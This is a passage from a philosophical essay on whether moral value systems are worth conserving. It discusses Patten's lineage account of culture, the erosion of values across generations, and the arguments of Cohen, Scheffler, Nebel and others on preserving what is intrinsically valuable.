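Terborgh explained the loss by listing what the children would lack, such as their father's archery, his language and his way of thinking. Yu and Shepard replied that he was treating a culture as a "static, species-like entity", and that the Machiguenga had been changing all along through their dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that those changes were incremental and this one was fundamental. Patten agrees that the culture is being lost but thinks Terborgh gives the wrong reason. A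 culture might survive even a fundamental change, but this time the Machiguenga are no longer the people bringing up the children.

Patten's own test is therefore *control of socialization*. A culture continues to the extent that its existing members control the processes that form the beliefs and values of newcomers, who are mostly children but may also be immigrants. These processes take place in families, schools, workplaces, government, the media and language, and perhaps now in children's conversations with AI systems. Members control an institution if they hold most of the powerful positions in it, or if most of the other participants already come from the group. So a village school full of Machiguenga children may be largely a Machiguenga school even if some of its teachers are not. A culture stops being passed on when its members give up control, as Misael does, or lose it by force,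 as many indigenous peoples did when governments sent their children to residential schools.

Quebec passes the test easily. The generation that made the Quiet Revolution had grown up mainly under the influence of older French-speaking Quebecers. It rejected much of what it had learned from them and then raised the next generation of French-speaking Quebecers itself.

Patten says that a later culture *continues* an earlier one, not that the two are the same culture. By 1800 there was a French culture in France and a French-Canadian culture in North America, both descended by unbroken transmission from the French culture of 1600. If each were the same culture as the one in 1600, they would be the same culture as each other, which they plainly were not. Patten takes this point about branching from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used it to argue that two people might each continue one earlier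 person without either being identical to that person.

On Patten's account, transmission also distinguishes one culture from another. People share a culture when a common set of influences has formed them and different influences have formed everyone else. He calls this the *social lineage account* and compares it to the way many biologists define a species. Biologists, too, have trouble finding traits that all and only the members of a species have. Since Ernst Mayr's work in the 1940s, they have tended to define a species as a population lineage that does not interbreed with others. An exact lookalike that evolved elsewhere would be a different species, and members of one lineage can vary considerably. (A species in this sense is not static, so Yu and Shepard could have chosen a better comparison.) Cultural lineages are separated socially rather than reproductively, and membership does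 not depend on ancestry. Immigrants from anywhere can join a lineage if its institutions form them or their children.

The lineage account gives the conservative the way she needed to tell her people's outlook from an exact double, without relying on the disputed idea that a culture is a created abstract object, like a novel.

### Objections to the lineage account

A critic may say that Patten has only moved the problem from shared beliefs to shared influences, since no two people have quite the same upbringing. Patten replies that the influences need not be identical, as long as certain important institutions and practices have shaped nearly every member and hardly anybody else.

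Patten's account may imply too many cultures, one for every county and every family. He accepts quite a lot of them, and borrows Scheffler's example of somebody who is culturally Western, American, Californian and northern Californian at once. But he thinks families often pass on the influence of the wider society and add little of their own. He also requires the influence to be strong enough to matter morally. How strong that is depends on why cultures matter, so he grants that which cultures there are depends partly on what inquirers care about.

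That concession does little harm in a debate about minority rights, but it is awkward for the argument for conserving value systems, in which we were supposed to identify existing particular things before asking whether they are valuable. If we draw a culture's boundaries by asking what matters, we have begun to judge its value while still identifying it. Still, people also decide where a historic neighbourhood begins and ends partly by their interests, and this does not stop them from wanting to keep it.

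According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Anne Phillips raises a different worry, that the people who control socialization may not represent everyone. Elders, priests or fathers may enforce norms that many members would reject if they could. This hardly shows that the lineage is broken, but it does mean that we can know from an unbroken lineage who taught the values without knowing how many of the people they taught ever agreed with them.

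*Maîtres Chez Nous* (2013), a reply to Patten, makes the broader charge that his account is still essentialist and cannot support the claims of communities that states have incorporated against their will. The second objection is worrying whether or not the first is right. If a state takes a people's children away and raises them itself, it has broken the continuity of their culture by Patten's test. The grandchildren's claim to be carrying on the same culture therefore becomes weaker the worse the state behaved. Patten can soften this by noting that control comes in degrees, and that even a brutal school system seldom removes every influence of family and community. Where one did, he would have to say that the culture ended and that the people's claims rest on the wrong done to them.

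### Lineage without content, and content without lineage

Patten wanted a concept of culture that could support minority rights. His account serves a conservative about values less well because, as he accepts, a lineage can continue while every value in it changes. People attached to particular features of their culture cannot count on those features surviving just because the culture does. Misael would be more likely to see the rituals he cares about continue in a Machiguenga village than in Boca Manu, but they might not continue there either.

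There are two kinds of continuity here. There is *continuity of content* when later people hold much the same values as earlier people. There is *continuity of lineage* when each generation's values were formed mainly under the influence of the previous generation of the same group. Either can occur without the other:

| | Much the same values | Very different values |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken lineage | An Amish settlement that brings up its children in much the same morality as their great-grandparents' | Quebec before and after the Quiet Revolution |
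| No shared lineage | Islanders who arrive at the European duelling code by themselves | Misael's grandchildren, if the town brings them up |

Someone who wanted to conserve the Catholic morality of Quebec in 1940 would not be reassured that French-speaking Quebecers never stopped bringing up their own children. The islanders' case has the opposite problem. Their duelling code, however similar to the European one, is a separate code, so it would not save the European one if that died out.

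A person can care about a lineage whatever its values become. Cohen cherished his old eraser although it had long since lost its shape, and someone might feel the same way about her people's tradition, and go on loving it after it had given up everything her grandparents believed. This attitude is not confused. But she loves a people or a tradition rather than its values, and she has no more reason than anyone else to mind when those values change.

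Lineage alone protects values very poorly, even when people change their minds slowly. Suppose a moral outlook consists of a hundred commitments, and each generation passes on 95% of the original commitments that have reached it and replaces the rest. After *n* generations, the share that remains is 0.95^n. At twenty-five years per generation, that is about 60% after 10 generations (250 years), less than half after 14 (350 years), and about 8% after 50 (1,250 years). The lineage is never broken, and parents would never notice a dramatic change, because they always agree with their own children on about nineteen matters in twenty.

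The result depends heavily on the rate. If each generation passed on 99%, about 60% would remain after 50 generations. The result also depends on treating all commitments alike, which is unrealistic because people change their minds about dress and table manners more readily than about murder. Suppose 20 of the hundred commitments pass to the next generation at a rate of 99.9% and the other 80 at 94%. The total loss in the first generation is still about 5%, but after 50 generations about 23 commitments remain, and 19 of those are from the more durable 20.

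On these figures, a people could keep a small core of values for a very long time while almost everything else changed. That core may not be enough to identify their value system, though, because the most durable commitments may be ones that nearly every people has, such as looking after one's children and not killing one's neighbours. Such a core would not distinguish one people's outlook from another's.

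### Requiring both

The natural response is to require both kinds of continuity, so that a later value system would continue an earlier one only if the lineage between them is unbroken and the content is still much the same. The islanders fail this test because they lack the lineage. Quebec's culture survives the Quiet Revolution, but its old Catholic morality may not.

Languages give some support to this combined view. In much of the former Roman Empire, each generation learned to talk from the one before, and Latin gradually became French, Spanish and Italian. If lineage were enough for a language to survive, Latin would still be alive, with hundreds of millions of speakers. Hardly anyone says it is, because the grammar and vocabulary have changed too much. Similar content is not enough either, as the example of the matching language on a distant planet showed. People already seem to require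 both lineage and similar content for languages, which consist largely of rules, so it would not be strange to require both for value systems.

The phrase "much the same" causes a difficulty. If we compare each generation only with the one before, the overlap is always 95%, so the outlook still counts as surviving after fifty generations, when only 8% of it is left. If we compare later generations with a fixed starting point, we need a cutoff, say one half. The tenth generation then continues the starting outlook, because it keeps 60% of it. The twentieth continues the tenth's outlook, if that outlook wears away at the same rate, but it does not continue the starting outlook, because it keeps only about 36% of it. Continuing an outlook therefore differs from being the same outlook, since if A is the same thing as B, and B is the same thing as C, then A is the same thing as C. Branching had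 already shown this difference for cultures, and using a cutoff shows it for value systems even when nothing branches.

Counting commitments also obscures disagreement about which of them matter most. A Quebecer who thinks the old outlook was essentially obedience to the Church will say that it ended in the 1960s. Another, who thinks it was essentially loyalty to a small French-speaking people on an English-speaking continent, may say that it survived well. A milder form of the essentialist objection therefore still applies. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about how much they have lost, even if not every change is a loss.

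It seems better to drop the cutoff and say that a value system survives to the degree that its content has been passed down in an unbroken lineage. We expect more than partial survival from a statue, but Cohen's main example was the college, which can also lose its character by degrees. If its fellows gave up one custom every few years, they might end with nothing that Cohen would have wanted to keep, even though no single vote had abolished the college. The problem for the conservative is that the reason to keep something that survives by degrees presumably also varies in strength. In the example with the hundred commitments, each generation gives up only a twentieth of what it received, so each has only a modest conservative reason to resist, yet together they lose nearly everything.

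### Revival after a gap

The Stoic schools of Greece and Rome had died out by the end of antiquity. Today some people read Epictetus and Marcus Aurelius and try to live as they advised, usually without the ancient belief that a divine reason governs the world. Much of the content has come back, but these readers were not brought up as Stoics, and the lineage has a gap of many centuries.

In two footnotes, Patten says that revivals usually begin with people who already identify with a culture and seek out its surviving members or, if there are none, expose themselves to its language, texts and practices. He grants that some cultures have apparently died out and then been revived, and holds that his definition of a distinct culture still applies to them. The definition does seem to apply, since the same old books may well shape all the revivalists. But such revivals are hard to reconcile with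 the test of control, because the books' authors are dead and can't control anything. The revivalists decide which books to read and which parts to ignore, using judgment that other people shaped.

Even so, modern Stoics differ from the islanders with their duelling code, because they took their outlook from the ancient Stoics and would not have it if the ancient Stoics had never lived. We can say either that Stoicism came back or that a new outlook descended from the old one. The choice matters little, because people who choose differently can still agree on what modern Stoics believe and where they got it.

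A shared name, however, matters very little to whether a value system has survived. Patten cites the philosopher Anthony Appiah's suggestion that Americans are more likely than ever to identify as members of groups, even though many of these groups barely exist as distinct cultures anymore. People can be proud of a heritage without holding its values or having grown up under its influence.

The gap itself matters to a conservative. If a value system exists only while somebody holds it, Stoicism did not exist as a value system in the year 1000, and the conservative thesis gives no reason to bring back what has gone. A monk who copied a Stoic manuscript then may have had excellent reasons, but conserving an existing moral outlook was not one of them. Once people live by Stoic principles again, the thesis applies to their outlook, whether or not it is the ancient one. So parents who let their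 own outlook lapse and trust their grandchildren to recover it from a library have not conserved it.

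## Whether a value system is valuable in itself

A mountain people might put hospitality to strangers above nearly everything else. They would give a traveller their last bread, and they think badly of a neighbour who would not. Someone who admires their moral outlook might mean any of several things, most of which do not bear on premise 3, that some value systems are finally valuable.

One admirer of the outlook thinks it is good for travellers to have food and shelter. That is praise for what people with this outlook value, and any other outlook that got travellers fed would do as well. Another admirer thinks it is good in itself that these people care about strangers, even in a winter when no strangers come. Some philosophers, such as Thomas Hurka, hold that loving what is good is itself good, but this final value belongs to the attitudes of particular people. A third admirer points out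 that the outlook is useful to the people themselves, who can count on a bed in every village.

Someone who accepts premise 3 must think the outlook is good for its own sake, as a symphony may be. Cohen's thesis protects the outlook only if it has this kind of value.

### Usefulness as a setting for choice

Kymlicka gives the best-known account of what a culture does for its members. People can choose how to live only from options they understand, and they learn from their culture what the options are and why anybody would want them. A girl cannot aspire to be a judge in a society that has no courts. Liberals, who want people to run their own lives, therefore have a reason to want everyone to have a secure culture in which to make their choices.

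If cultures were valuable only in this way, a good replacement would be enough. Kymlicka replies that moving from one culture to another is hard and that most people do not want to do it. He compares giving up one's culture to taking a vow of poverty, which people may choose to do but should not have to. This is a strong argument against making the present members move, but it does not apply to their grandchildren, who would grow up in the replacement and have no move to make. Kymlicka's argument also protects a culture's structure and not its character, so French-speaking Quebecers lost nothing it protects when they gave up their old Catholic morality.

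*A Liberal Defence of the Intrinsic Value of Cultures* (2008) argues that Kymlicka's instrumental account fails and that liberals need the idea that cultures are intrinsically valuable. If that is right, it gives defenders of minority rights a motive to accept something like premise 3, but not evidence that it is true. The article also reports the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a culture has non-instrumental value for its members. That leaves open whether outsiders have a reason to mind when the culture ends, and premise 3 needs a value that would give them one.

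### The analogy with nature

Some environmental philosophers hold that non-human natural things, such as species, are valuable in themselves, regardless of their use to people. Albert Musschenga developed a parallel theory for cultures in *Intrinsic Value as a Reason for the Preservation of Minority Cultures* (1998). By then, Dutch policy had shifted from supporting minorities' distinctiveness to getting their members into work. Musschenga concluded that the Dutch majority should preserve minority cultures that are clearly deviant and have considerable intrinsic value.

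The parallel between species and cultures helps against the objection that only things that can feel can be valuable for their own sake. Anyone who accepts that a species of orchid can be valuable in this way has no general reason to insist that a culture must be able to feel to be so. But the parallel shows only that a culture could be valuable for its own sake, not that any culture is.

A culture includes songs, cooking, boats and festivals as well as values. To apply Musschenga's conclusion to a value system, we would have to set aside everything except the values and ask whether they are still worth keeping for their own sake. For the mountain people, that leaves the way they rank hospitality against thrift, safety and family, and this ranking is harder to admire when it is separated from their meals.

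### An achievement of many generations

In a 1972 appeal quoted in the Canadian Centre for Ethnomusicology's *Cultural Equity*, the American folklorist Alan Lomax argued that all cultures are equally valuable, thinking particularly of their languages and music. Part of his argument is that languages and music are useful, because they enrich people's lives and contain discoveries about the world. But Lomax also called each of them a collective creation in which some branch of humanity "invested its genius across the centuries". Someone who never learned the language or sang the songs could still care about them for that reason.

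A moral outlook can be a collective creation too. Since the early Middle Ages, rabbis have written responsa, which are answers to practical questions of conduct, and later rabbis have built on, qualified and disagreed with earlier answers. The resulting outlook has some of the merits of a cathedral built over three centuries. It required skill and patience, and no one person could have produced it.

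Genius does not guarantee a good result, however. According to Scientific American's *Last of Their Kind*, all cultures draw on similar reserves of raw genius, and some of it went into refining the duelling code. Achievement can give an outlook final value only if what people achieved was good. Whether a mistaken outlook can be valuable at all is a separate question.

A sceptic may also say that the achievement is in the past and cannot be undone. A difficult proof remains an achievement after mathematicians stop using it, and we could honour the rabbis by keeping their books. This is less convincing for an achievement that exists only while people keep it up, such as a garden or an orchestra's way of playing. The responsa are partly like that. A library can keep the answers, but the ability to judge new cases in light of them exists only in people who practise it. A better outlook from elsewhere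 might also be an achievement, but a different one.

### Diversity and rarity

Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, draw on earlier work about biodiversity and social diversity to study whether diversity of any type is valuable in itself. If it is, the final value would belong to the whole range of the world's value systems, because diversity is a feature of a collection. Each system would be valuable as a contributor to that range, and a replacement that differed from the others at least as much as the original did would contribute at least as much. If a people gave up an outlook very like their neighbours' for one that nobody had ever held, diversity would increase, so the value of diversity would favour the change.

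The number of outlooks is a poor measure of diversity. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, describes a choice between saving one species alone on a long evolutionary branch and saving four species with close relatives. There is a case for saving the one because it is the most distinctive. By the same reasoning, losing an isolated people's outlook might matter more than losing several similar ones. This fits Musschenga's restriction to clearly deviant cultures.

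Bradford, in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, gives a good argument against the idea that being one of a kind makes an individual outlook more valuable. It is widely accepted that we have some reason to bring about what is good. So if uniqueness made good things better, we would have some reason to destroy all but one of the 650 or so surviving Stradivarius violins, since the last one would then be unique. Bradford thinks we have no such reason at all. Likewise, nobody has even a slight reason to stamp out similar moralities to make their own rarer.

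### A history that nothing else has

In *Irreplaceable Value* (2024), Bradford proposes a different explanation of why such violins are precious. A thing's value is irreplaceable when what makes it good depends on a property that nothing new can have. Being made by Stradivari is such a property, because no new violin can have it, even if later makers surpass him.

Nearly everything, even a dirty penny, has some property of this sort, so Bradford requires the property to be central to what makes the thing good. Specks of dust help to colour a sunset, but other specks would have done just as well. The age of the dirt on a two-hundred-year-old Shaker chair does matter, because the patina would be fake if the dirt had got there last year.

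If the mountain people's outlook is good because it is kind and sensible, its origin is not part of what makes it good, just as the dust is not part of what makes the sunset good. Somebody could devise an equally kind and sensible outlook tomorrow. If the outlook is good as the work of forty generations, its origin is central to its value, and no new outlook could have the same value. Every value system has a unique history, so uniqueness adds little by itself. It matters only if the history is already part of what is good about the system.

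If a value system is valuable in itself, the reason to preserve it can be strong. Bradford holds that the reason to protect a thing with irreplaceable value grows as others of the same origin disappear, even though the thing itself gets no better. If three valleys shared the mountain people's outlook and two gave it up, the third would have more reason to keep it. Other reasons could still outweigh this one, and Bradford does not think anyone should live on thin gruel for life to save a minor painting by Thomas Kinkade.

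Matthes doubts that historical value has much to do with irreplaceability. On his account, a thing is irreplaceable in the relevant sense only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same way. Someone who wants a guitar that Jimi Hendrix played may have no reason to refuse another guitar that Hendrix played. Matthes argues that people value such things for the connection they offer with a significant past, and several things can offer the same connection. Practices can offer it as well as physical objects, and Matthes gives the tea ceremony as an example in *Engaging with the Past*.

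If this is right, history is a weaker reason to keep a particular set of values than it seems. In 1800, French culture and French-Canadian culture both offered a connection with the France of 1600. A reformed value system can offer one too. Quebec's values today grew out of an upbringing in the old Catholic ones, so a Quebecer who wants a link with the colony's founders has not obviously lost it. This kind of historical value is a better reason to keep a lineage unbroken than to keep its content the same.

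Premise 3 does not require any value system to be irreplaceable in Matthes's sense. If premise 1 is true, there is an extra reason to conserve every finally valuable thing, whether or not something else is valuable in the same way. But Matthes has a counterexample to such a broad claim. You pick a handful of flowers from a field full of equally beautiful ones, and a child steals them. You pick another handful and have nothing to regret, even if each flower was beautiful in itself. A conservative who accepts this verdict should restrict premise 1 to things whose value is irreplaceable, and must then strengthen premise 3 to the claim that some value systems are valuable in a way that no substitute could be.

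### When keeping the old outlook is simply choosing the better one

Finding more value in an old outlook may make conservatism unnecessary as a reason to keep it. Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, argued that utilitarianism cannot in principle justify preserving things that are irreplaceable because of their history. But a consequentialist need not be a utilitarian, and can count an old outlook's history as part of its value, as Sass has the consequentialist do with the customs of All Souls. If the work of forty generations makes an outlook valuable in itself, it may have more value overall than a newer outlook that is slightly kinder. People who keep the old outlook are then just choosing the more valuable option.

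Sass answers for the conservative that the reason to preserve a thing can be stronger than the reason to create it. He imagines a town that could replace its cathedral with a theme park. Many people would say it should keep the cathedral. He then imagines that the town has no cathedral and must choose which of the two to build. He supposes that planning rules would delay the theme park until a new cathedral would have acquired the significance of the old one, so that history doesn't affect the comparison. Even so, it may seem right to build the theme park.

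Sass illustrates this pattern with weights of 90 for the reason to create the cathedral, 95 for the reason to create the theme park, and 98 for the reason to preserve an existing cathedral. Similarly, the founders of a new settlement might be right to teach their children the slightly better of two outlooks, even though a people already living by the other should keep it. A consequentialist can reject these judgments, or suspect that people who share them still think the existing cathedral is more valuable.

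The Mirrored Histories case in *Conservatism Reconsidered* deals with that suspicion better. It compares two histories in which a valuable thing exists for equally long. In one, the thing has always existed and ends at a given moment, while in the other it begins at that moment and never ends. Time has to be infinite in both directions, since otherwise the thing that begins would eventually end too, along with everything else. Valuing age cannot explain a preference for the history in which the thing begins. If anything, it favours the one in which the thing ends, because there it has an endless past on every day that it exists.

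### Two outlooks in mirrored histories

The case can be adapted to value systems. Suppose an eastern and a western people have always lived side by side and always will. There are two outlooks, equally good, and people live equally well by either. The histories differ as follows:

- **Loss:** The easterners have always had their own outlook. One day they calmly give it up for the western one, by which both peoples then live for ever.
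- **Gain:** Both peoples have always lived by the western outlook. One day the easterners calmly take up the eastern one, and they keep it for ever.

The eastern outlook lasts equally long in both histories, and so does the diversity of having two outlooks. A value system ends only in Loss, so if someone with no stake in either people prefers Gain, they seem to mind the ending itself. If the peoples differed only in which side of the road they drove on, hardly anybody would care which history was actual. Anyone equally indifferent about the outlooks presumably rejects premise 1 or premise 3.

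A preference for Gain has another possible explanation, however. Many people like a story to end with more than it began with. The philosopher David Velleman has argued that a life that gets better can be a better life than one that gets worse, even if the good moments in both add up to the same amount. A consequentialist could say something similar about histories. To exclude this, we need two histories in which nothing rises or falls:

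- **Steady:** The easterners keep their outlook for ever.
- **Exchange:** One day they replace it with a third outlook that is just as good.

The conservative prefers Steady to Exchange. Valuing improvement cannot explain that preference, but valuing age can, because the old outlook has existed longer than its replacement. So a consequentialist needs one explanation for preferring Gain to Loss and another for preferring Steady to Exchange. A conservative can explain both preferences by saying that the end of a valuable thing is regrettable.

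This would be some evidence for conserving value systems if people clearly had both preferences, but it is not obvious that they do. In Exchange, the easterners go on living well by standards they believe in, and a spectator may feel that they have merely changed their minds. The cases also leave out part of the best ground for final value, because an outlook that has always existed cannot be valuable as something that a people built up from nothing.

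### The whole, its parts and the lives people live by it

The spectator may be unmoved because final value lies in people's lives, and the easterners' lives go as well as before. Sass has a related doubt about cultural heritage. Saying that a heritage has value beyond that of the things that sustain it treats it as a kind of abstract object, which some people will find metaphysically odd. A value system's existence depends on people living by it, so a sceptic can say that all the final value is in those lives.

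This need not make the outlook a mere tool. Bradford allows that even someone who thinks all value consists in what is good for sentient beings can treat a painting as part of a valuable whole that includes someone's appreciation of it. A value system is even more clearly part of the lives people live by it, since describing what is good about a devout nun's life requires mentioning what she cares about. But a part of a valuable whole need not be valuable for its own sake. If the lives, rather than the outlook, are valuable for their own sake, premise 1 gives a reason to conserve those lives, which will all end anyway, but no reason to bring up the next generation in the same outlook.

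Final value might instead belong to some parts of an outlook and not to others. Someone may treasure the mountain people's hospitality but not their contempt for anyone who fails to provide it. On this view, the mountain people could give up the contempt without losing anything of final value. But commitments often depend on one another. G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and moral outlooks are good examples. Deference to the old may be gracious where the old are expected to protect the young, and oppressive where they are not. If the mountain people stopped thinking badly of inhospitable neighbours, their hospitality might not last.

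A defender of premise 3 has to identify something good about a value system that would be missing even if its holders lived equally well by different but equally good standards. The most likely candidate is the balance that a people has worked out among its commitments over many generations, and the skill of applying that balance to new cases. Kindness and usefulness don't qualify, because the other value system could have both. It isn't strange to value such a balance and skill for their own sake, since people keep up crafts such as calligraphy long after easier methods have become available. But the defender still has to show that the balance and the skill are good in themselves, and not just good for the people who live by them. If they are, premise 3 is true of some value systems, though probably not of those that people adopted ready-made or never thought much about.

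## Three reasons for preserving what exists, applied to value systems

A neighbour may agree that the mountain people's outlook is valuable for its own sake and still ask why they should keep it when another, equally good outlook is available to them. Saying that theirs is valuable doesn't answer the question, since the other one is too, and saying that it already exists only repeats premise 1, that the existence of a finally valuable thing is a reason to conserve it.

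Nebel distinguishes three principles that might explain why existence matters. Cohen's existential conservatism applies to everything that exists and is valuable for its own sake. Attitudinal conservatism, which Nebel finds in Scheffler, applies to valuable things that somebody values. Nebel proposes object-affecting conservatism, which applies to things that can be better or worse off.

### Respect for what exists

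Cohen argues that we should keep valuable things out of a kind of respect, but Nebel's example of Princess Diana's two dresses showed that someone can value a thing for its own sake without minding if it is exchanged for another. Respect therefore does not explain why we should regret the loss of a valuable thing itself, beyond the loss of its value.

Cohen could reply that nothing explains this, because the principle is basic. But then it ought to hold generally, and Nebel easily finds exceptions. Sandcastles and chalk pavement drawings may be valuable for their own sake, and we may be sorry when the tide or rain destroys them, but we have no reason to make them last as long as possible. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has suggested that some things, such as conversations and musical performances, would be worse or no longer be themselves if they never ended. Nebel answers that someone who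 doesn't preserve a sandcastle because doing so would make it less valuable is looking after its value rather than the sandcastle. Cohen made the same complaint about people who trade in statues. Nebel also doubts that we would have a reason to varnish the sandcastle even if that could preserve it without affecting its value.

### Outlooks that are meant to end

Some value systems, like sandcastles, can be valuable without being worth preserving for ever. Members of a resistance movement in an occupied country may live for years by a code of secrecy, obedience and readiness to die. It may be a fine code, and they may miss the comradeship afterwards, but they always hoped for a day when nobody would need it. Keeping the code in peacetime would be an odd way to honour them. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, gives childhood as an example of something valuable that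 it would be misguided to want to preserve for ever. The same is true of a child's moral outlook, in which rules have no exceptions and every slice of cake must be exactly the same size.

Most moral outlooks are not meant to be temporary. The resistance code was meant for the occupation, but the mountain people do not think that strangers should get bread only until the roads improve. Many religions teach that their commandments hold for all time. An exemption for things that are meant to pass would therefore cover very few moral outlooks.

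People who expect to improve their outlook are a harder case. Suppose a community values honest criticism more than loyalty to received opinion, and regards all its current moral views as provisional. When its members replace one of these views with a better one, they are living by their outlook, and anyone who stopped them would be preserving their opinions while sacrificing what they care about most. Yet the outlook as a whole is not meant to end, because they would lose something if they stopped welcoming criticism. A conservative can accept that many views within a value system are temporary and still want to preserve the way people hold them.

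### Lost outlooks and new ones

Existential conservatism gives no reason to bring back what has gone, as the example of the transformed All Souls showed. In a similar example from Nebel, scholars could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* only by destroying a fake one by the medieval philosopher Averroes. Quigley thinks such examples prove less than they seem to, because the original is presumably better than its replacement, which is reason enough to prefer it. A fair test needs an original and a replacement of equal value. Quigley believes that even then a conservative should feel some pull towards a recently lost original.

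Suppose a government brings up one generation of the mountain people in a different but equally good outlook, and then falls from power. As long as some grandparents still live by the old outlook, it exists, and existential conservatism gives a reason to keep it. When the last of them dies, that reason is gone, and only the outlook the government brought in has a claim to conservation. It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether one person is still alive. The problem should at least arise less often for value systems than for statues, since an outlook usually takes a generation or more to disappear.

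The principle also seems to protect new things too strongly. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could make a finer statue, of Eve, by destroying his *David* and reusing its rare material. Many people would want him to leave *David* alone. They then imagine that there is enough material for both statues, but as soon as Michelangelo finishes Eve, he thinks of a better statue that he could make only by destroying her. The case for destroying Eve seems much stronger than the case for destroying *David*, although both statues exist. Pugh and colleagues infer that our reluctance to lose *David* comes largely from its history and our relation to it.

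Similarly, few people would see much to regret if a commune replaced a moral outlook it drew up last Tuesday with a slightly better one it thought of today. A defender of premise 1 can say that there is still a small reason against the change, and *Conservatism Reconsidered* gives this some support with its Mirrored Histories case. If existential conservatism is true, everybody has such a reason to keep every finally valuable system that exists. But the commune's case suggests that the reason is weak unless something else, such as a long history, adds to it.

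### Valuing something and wanting to keep it

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) connects conservatism with what it is to value something. As Kumar (2018) presents Scheffler's account in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, valuing a thing for its own sake involves believing that it is worth valuing, being open to feelings about it (such as distress if it is harmed), regarding those feelings as appropriate, and treating facts about it as reasons to act. We can therefore believe that something is valuable without valuing it, as many people do with opera. Someone who values an antique rug that has been in her family for generations has reasons to look after it that she does not have for other rugs, however fine.

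These reasons normally include a reason to preserve the thing. Nebel's resulting principle is that if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. The bias towards existing things arises because to value something is to be attached to it, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that has never existed. You may expect to love a friend you have not yet met, but you can't be attached to her now.

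Cholbi doubts that valuing is so closely tied to preserving. A person who says she values something, such as childhood, but does not want to preserve it does not seem confused. Cholbi finds it more plausible that anyone who wants to preserve a thing must value it. But Scheffler claimed only "something approaching a conceptual connection", so he can allow exceptions that depend on why a person values the thing. Nebel offers one on Scheffler's behalf, that someone who values a chalk drawing partly because it will fade has no reason to stop it fading. The view also gives a more natural account of loss, since people may remain attached to an old thing for a while and need time to become attached to its replacement.

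### Whether people value their value systems

People have to step back from what they care about before they notice that they have a value system. A mountain villager who gives a traveller her last bread is thinking about the traveller. If you asked her what she valued, she might mention her guests, her children and God, but probably not the mountain people's value system. Likewise, a historian values the truth about the past, and a loyal friend values his friend.

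This is a serious difficulty for defending value systems by appeal to attitudinal conservatism. The principle might protect nearly everything people care about except the value systems that lead them to care about it. It gives a nun who values God but not the Catholic outlook no reason to preserve that outlook, and God does not need preserving. It gives a man who values his friend a reason to keep that friend, but no reason to ensure that people two hundred years from now share his ideas about friendship.

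Scheffler discusses a similar problem about traditions in *The Normativity of Tradition*, an essay that Kumar examines. Suppose a community keeps a weekly day of rest. If the members keep it only because their ancestors did, their reason is poor, since their ancestors did many things that nobody needs to repeat. If they keep it because rest is good for people or because God commanded it, the tradition seems to add nothing, since someone who had never heard of it could act for the same reason.

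Scheffler replies that a tradition offers more than its principles. The principle that we should be generous to the poor does not settle how or when to give, and traditions supply customs developed over a long time. A person may also come to feel that what her tradition stands for is what she stands for, so that she would hardly recognize herself without it. By keeping the tradition up, she also joins what Scheffler calls a "custodial chain", a line of people who have looked after the same values and who connect her with times she will never see.

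Kumar objects that none of this shows that it is rational to value a tradition for its own sake. Customs about giving look like means to generosity. A person's sense of who she is may depend on only a few of her tradition's values, so she need value only those. Her family could connect her with the past and the future just as well as her tradition does. These objections are fair, but Scheffler did not claim that valuing traditions this way is rational. He asked why people value traditions, not whether they should. Attitudinal conservatism requires both that people value a thing and that it is worth valuing. Scheffler's answers support the claim that people value traditions, and the argument for conserving value systems already relies on premise 3 to show that they are worth valuing.

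We can test whether people value an outlook or only the things it leads them to care about. Suppose the mountain people's grandchildren build a hostel, so that no traveller ever goes hungry again, and then stop thinking of strangers as their concern. Grandparents who cared only about travellers should be delighted. Others would feel that their grandchildren had lost something fine, which is good evidence that they value the outlook itself.

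Such feelings tend to come when an outlook is in danger, or when people meet others who live differently. Attitudinal conservatism therefore implies, oddly, that a villager who lives wholeheartedly by the old outlook without thinking about it may have less reason to preserve it than a cousin in the city who collects its proverbs. Scheffler can reduce the oddity by pointing out that valuing is partly a matter of how people would react, so the villager may already value her outlook if she would be distressed to lose it.

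### Outsiders and descendants

Nebel reports not personally valuing opera, Christianity, Slavic literature or other people's children, but having some reason to preserve them. Christianity is the closest of these to a value system. Attitudinal conservatism gives people who do not value it no direct reason to preserve it, but they do have reason not to harm Christians, who value it a great deal. Quigley finds this explanation convincing. Nebel thinks it is incomplete, because losing something you value might make way for something you would value even more, leaving you slightly better off overall. Nebel believes that others should still prevent the loss if they easily can, and concern for your welfare does not explain why.

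That objection is especially relevant to value systems, because converts often come to value their new outlook more than their old one. If the mountain people would be a little happier after converting, an outsider who cares about them has a reason to welcome the conversion. Only someone who values the old outlook itself has a conservative reason to regret the conversion. A reader who knows that outlook from one magazine article probably does not know it well enough to value it in Scheffler's sense.

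Present holders who value their outlook have a reason to pass it on, and Scheffler argues that conservatism of this kind supports concern for future generations. But grandchildren who grow up without the outlook do not inherit that reason. Scheffler can accept this, since he denies that we have a general duty to care about every valuable thing. Attitudinal conservatism therefore supports only a restricted version of premise 1, that a thing's existence gives a reason to conserve it only to people who have come to value it.

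People value admirable features of their heritage that disappeared before they were born, which is a reason to relax the acquaintance requirement. But as Nebel points out, if a vivid idea of a past thing is enough for attachment, a vivid idea of a future thing should be enough too. A reformer who loves a morality that nobody has yet lived by would then have the same sort of reason to bring it about as her neighbours have to keep the old one. People usually remember the past in more detail than they imagine the future, but this is a difference of degree, and a reformer who has spent thirty years working out her ideal may know it better than her neighbours know their own outlook.

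### The good of the thing itself

Object-affecting conservatism begins from a doubt about what value is. G. E. Moore thought of goodness somewhat like weight, as a property found in people's lives and elsewhere. On his view, the amount of goodness stays the same if an equally good thing replaces one that has gone, just as you still have three grams if you replace one three-gram weight with another. Nebel thinks this is the wrong picture of why people matter, and distinguishes two other kinds of value. A thing has *status-value* if it is worth caring about for its own sake, and it has *a good* if events can be better or worse for it.

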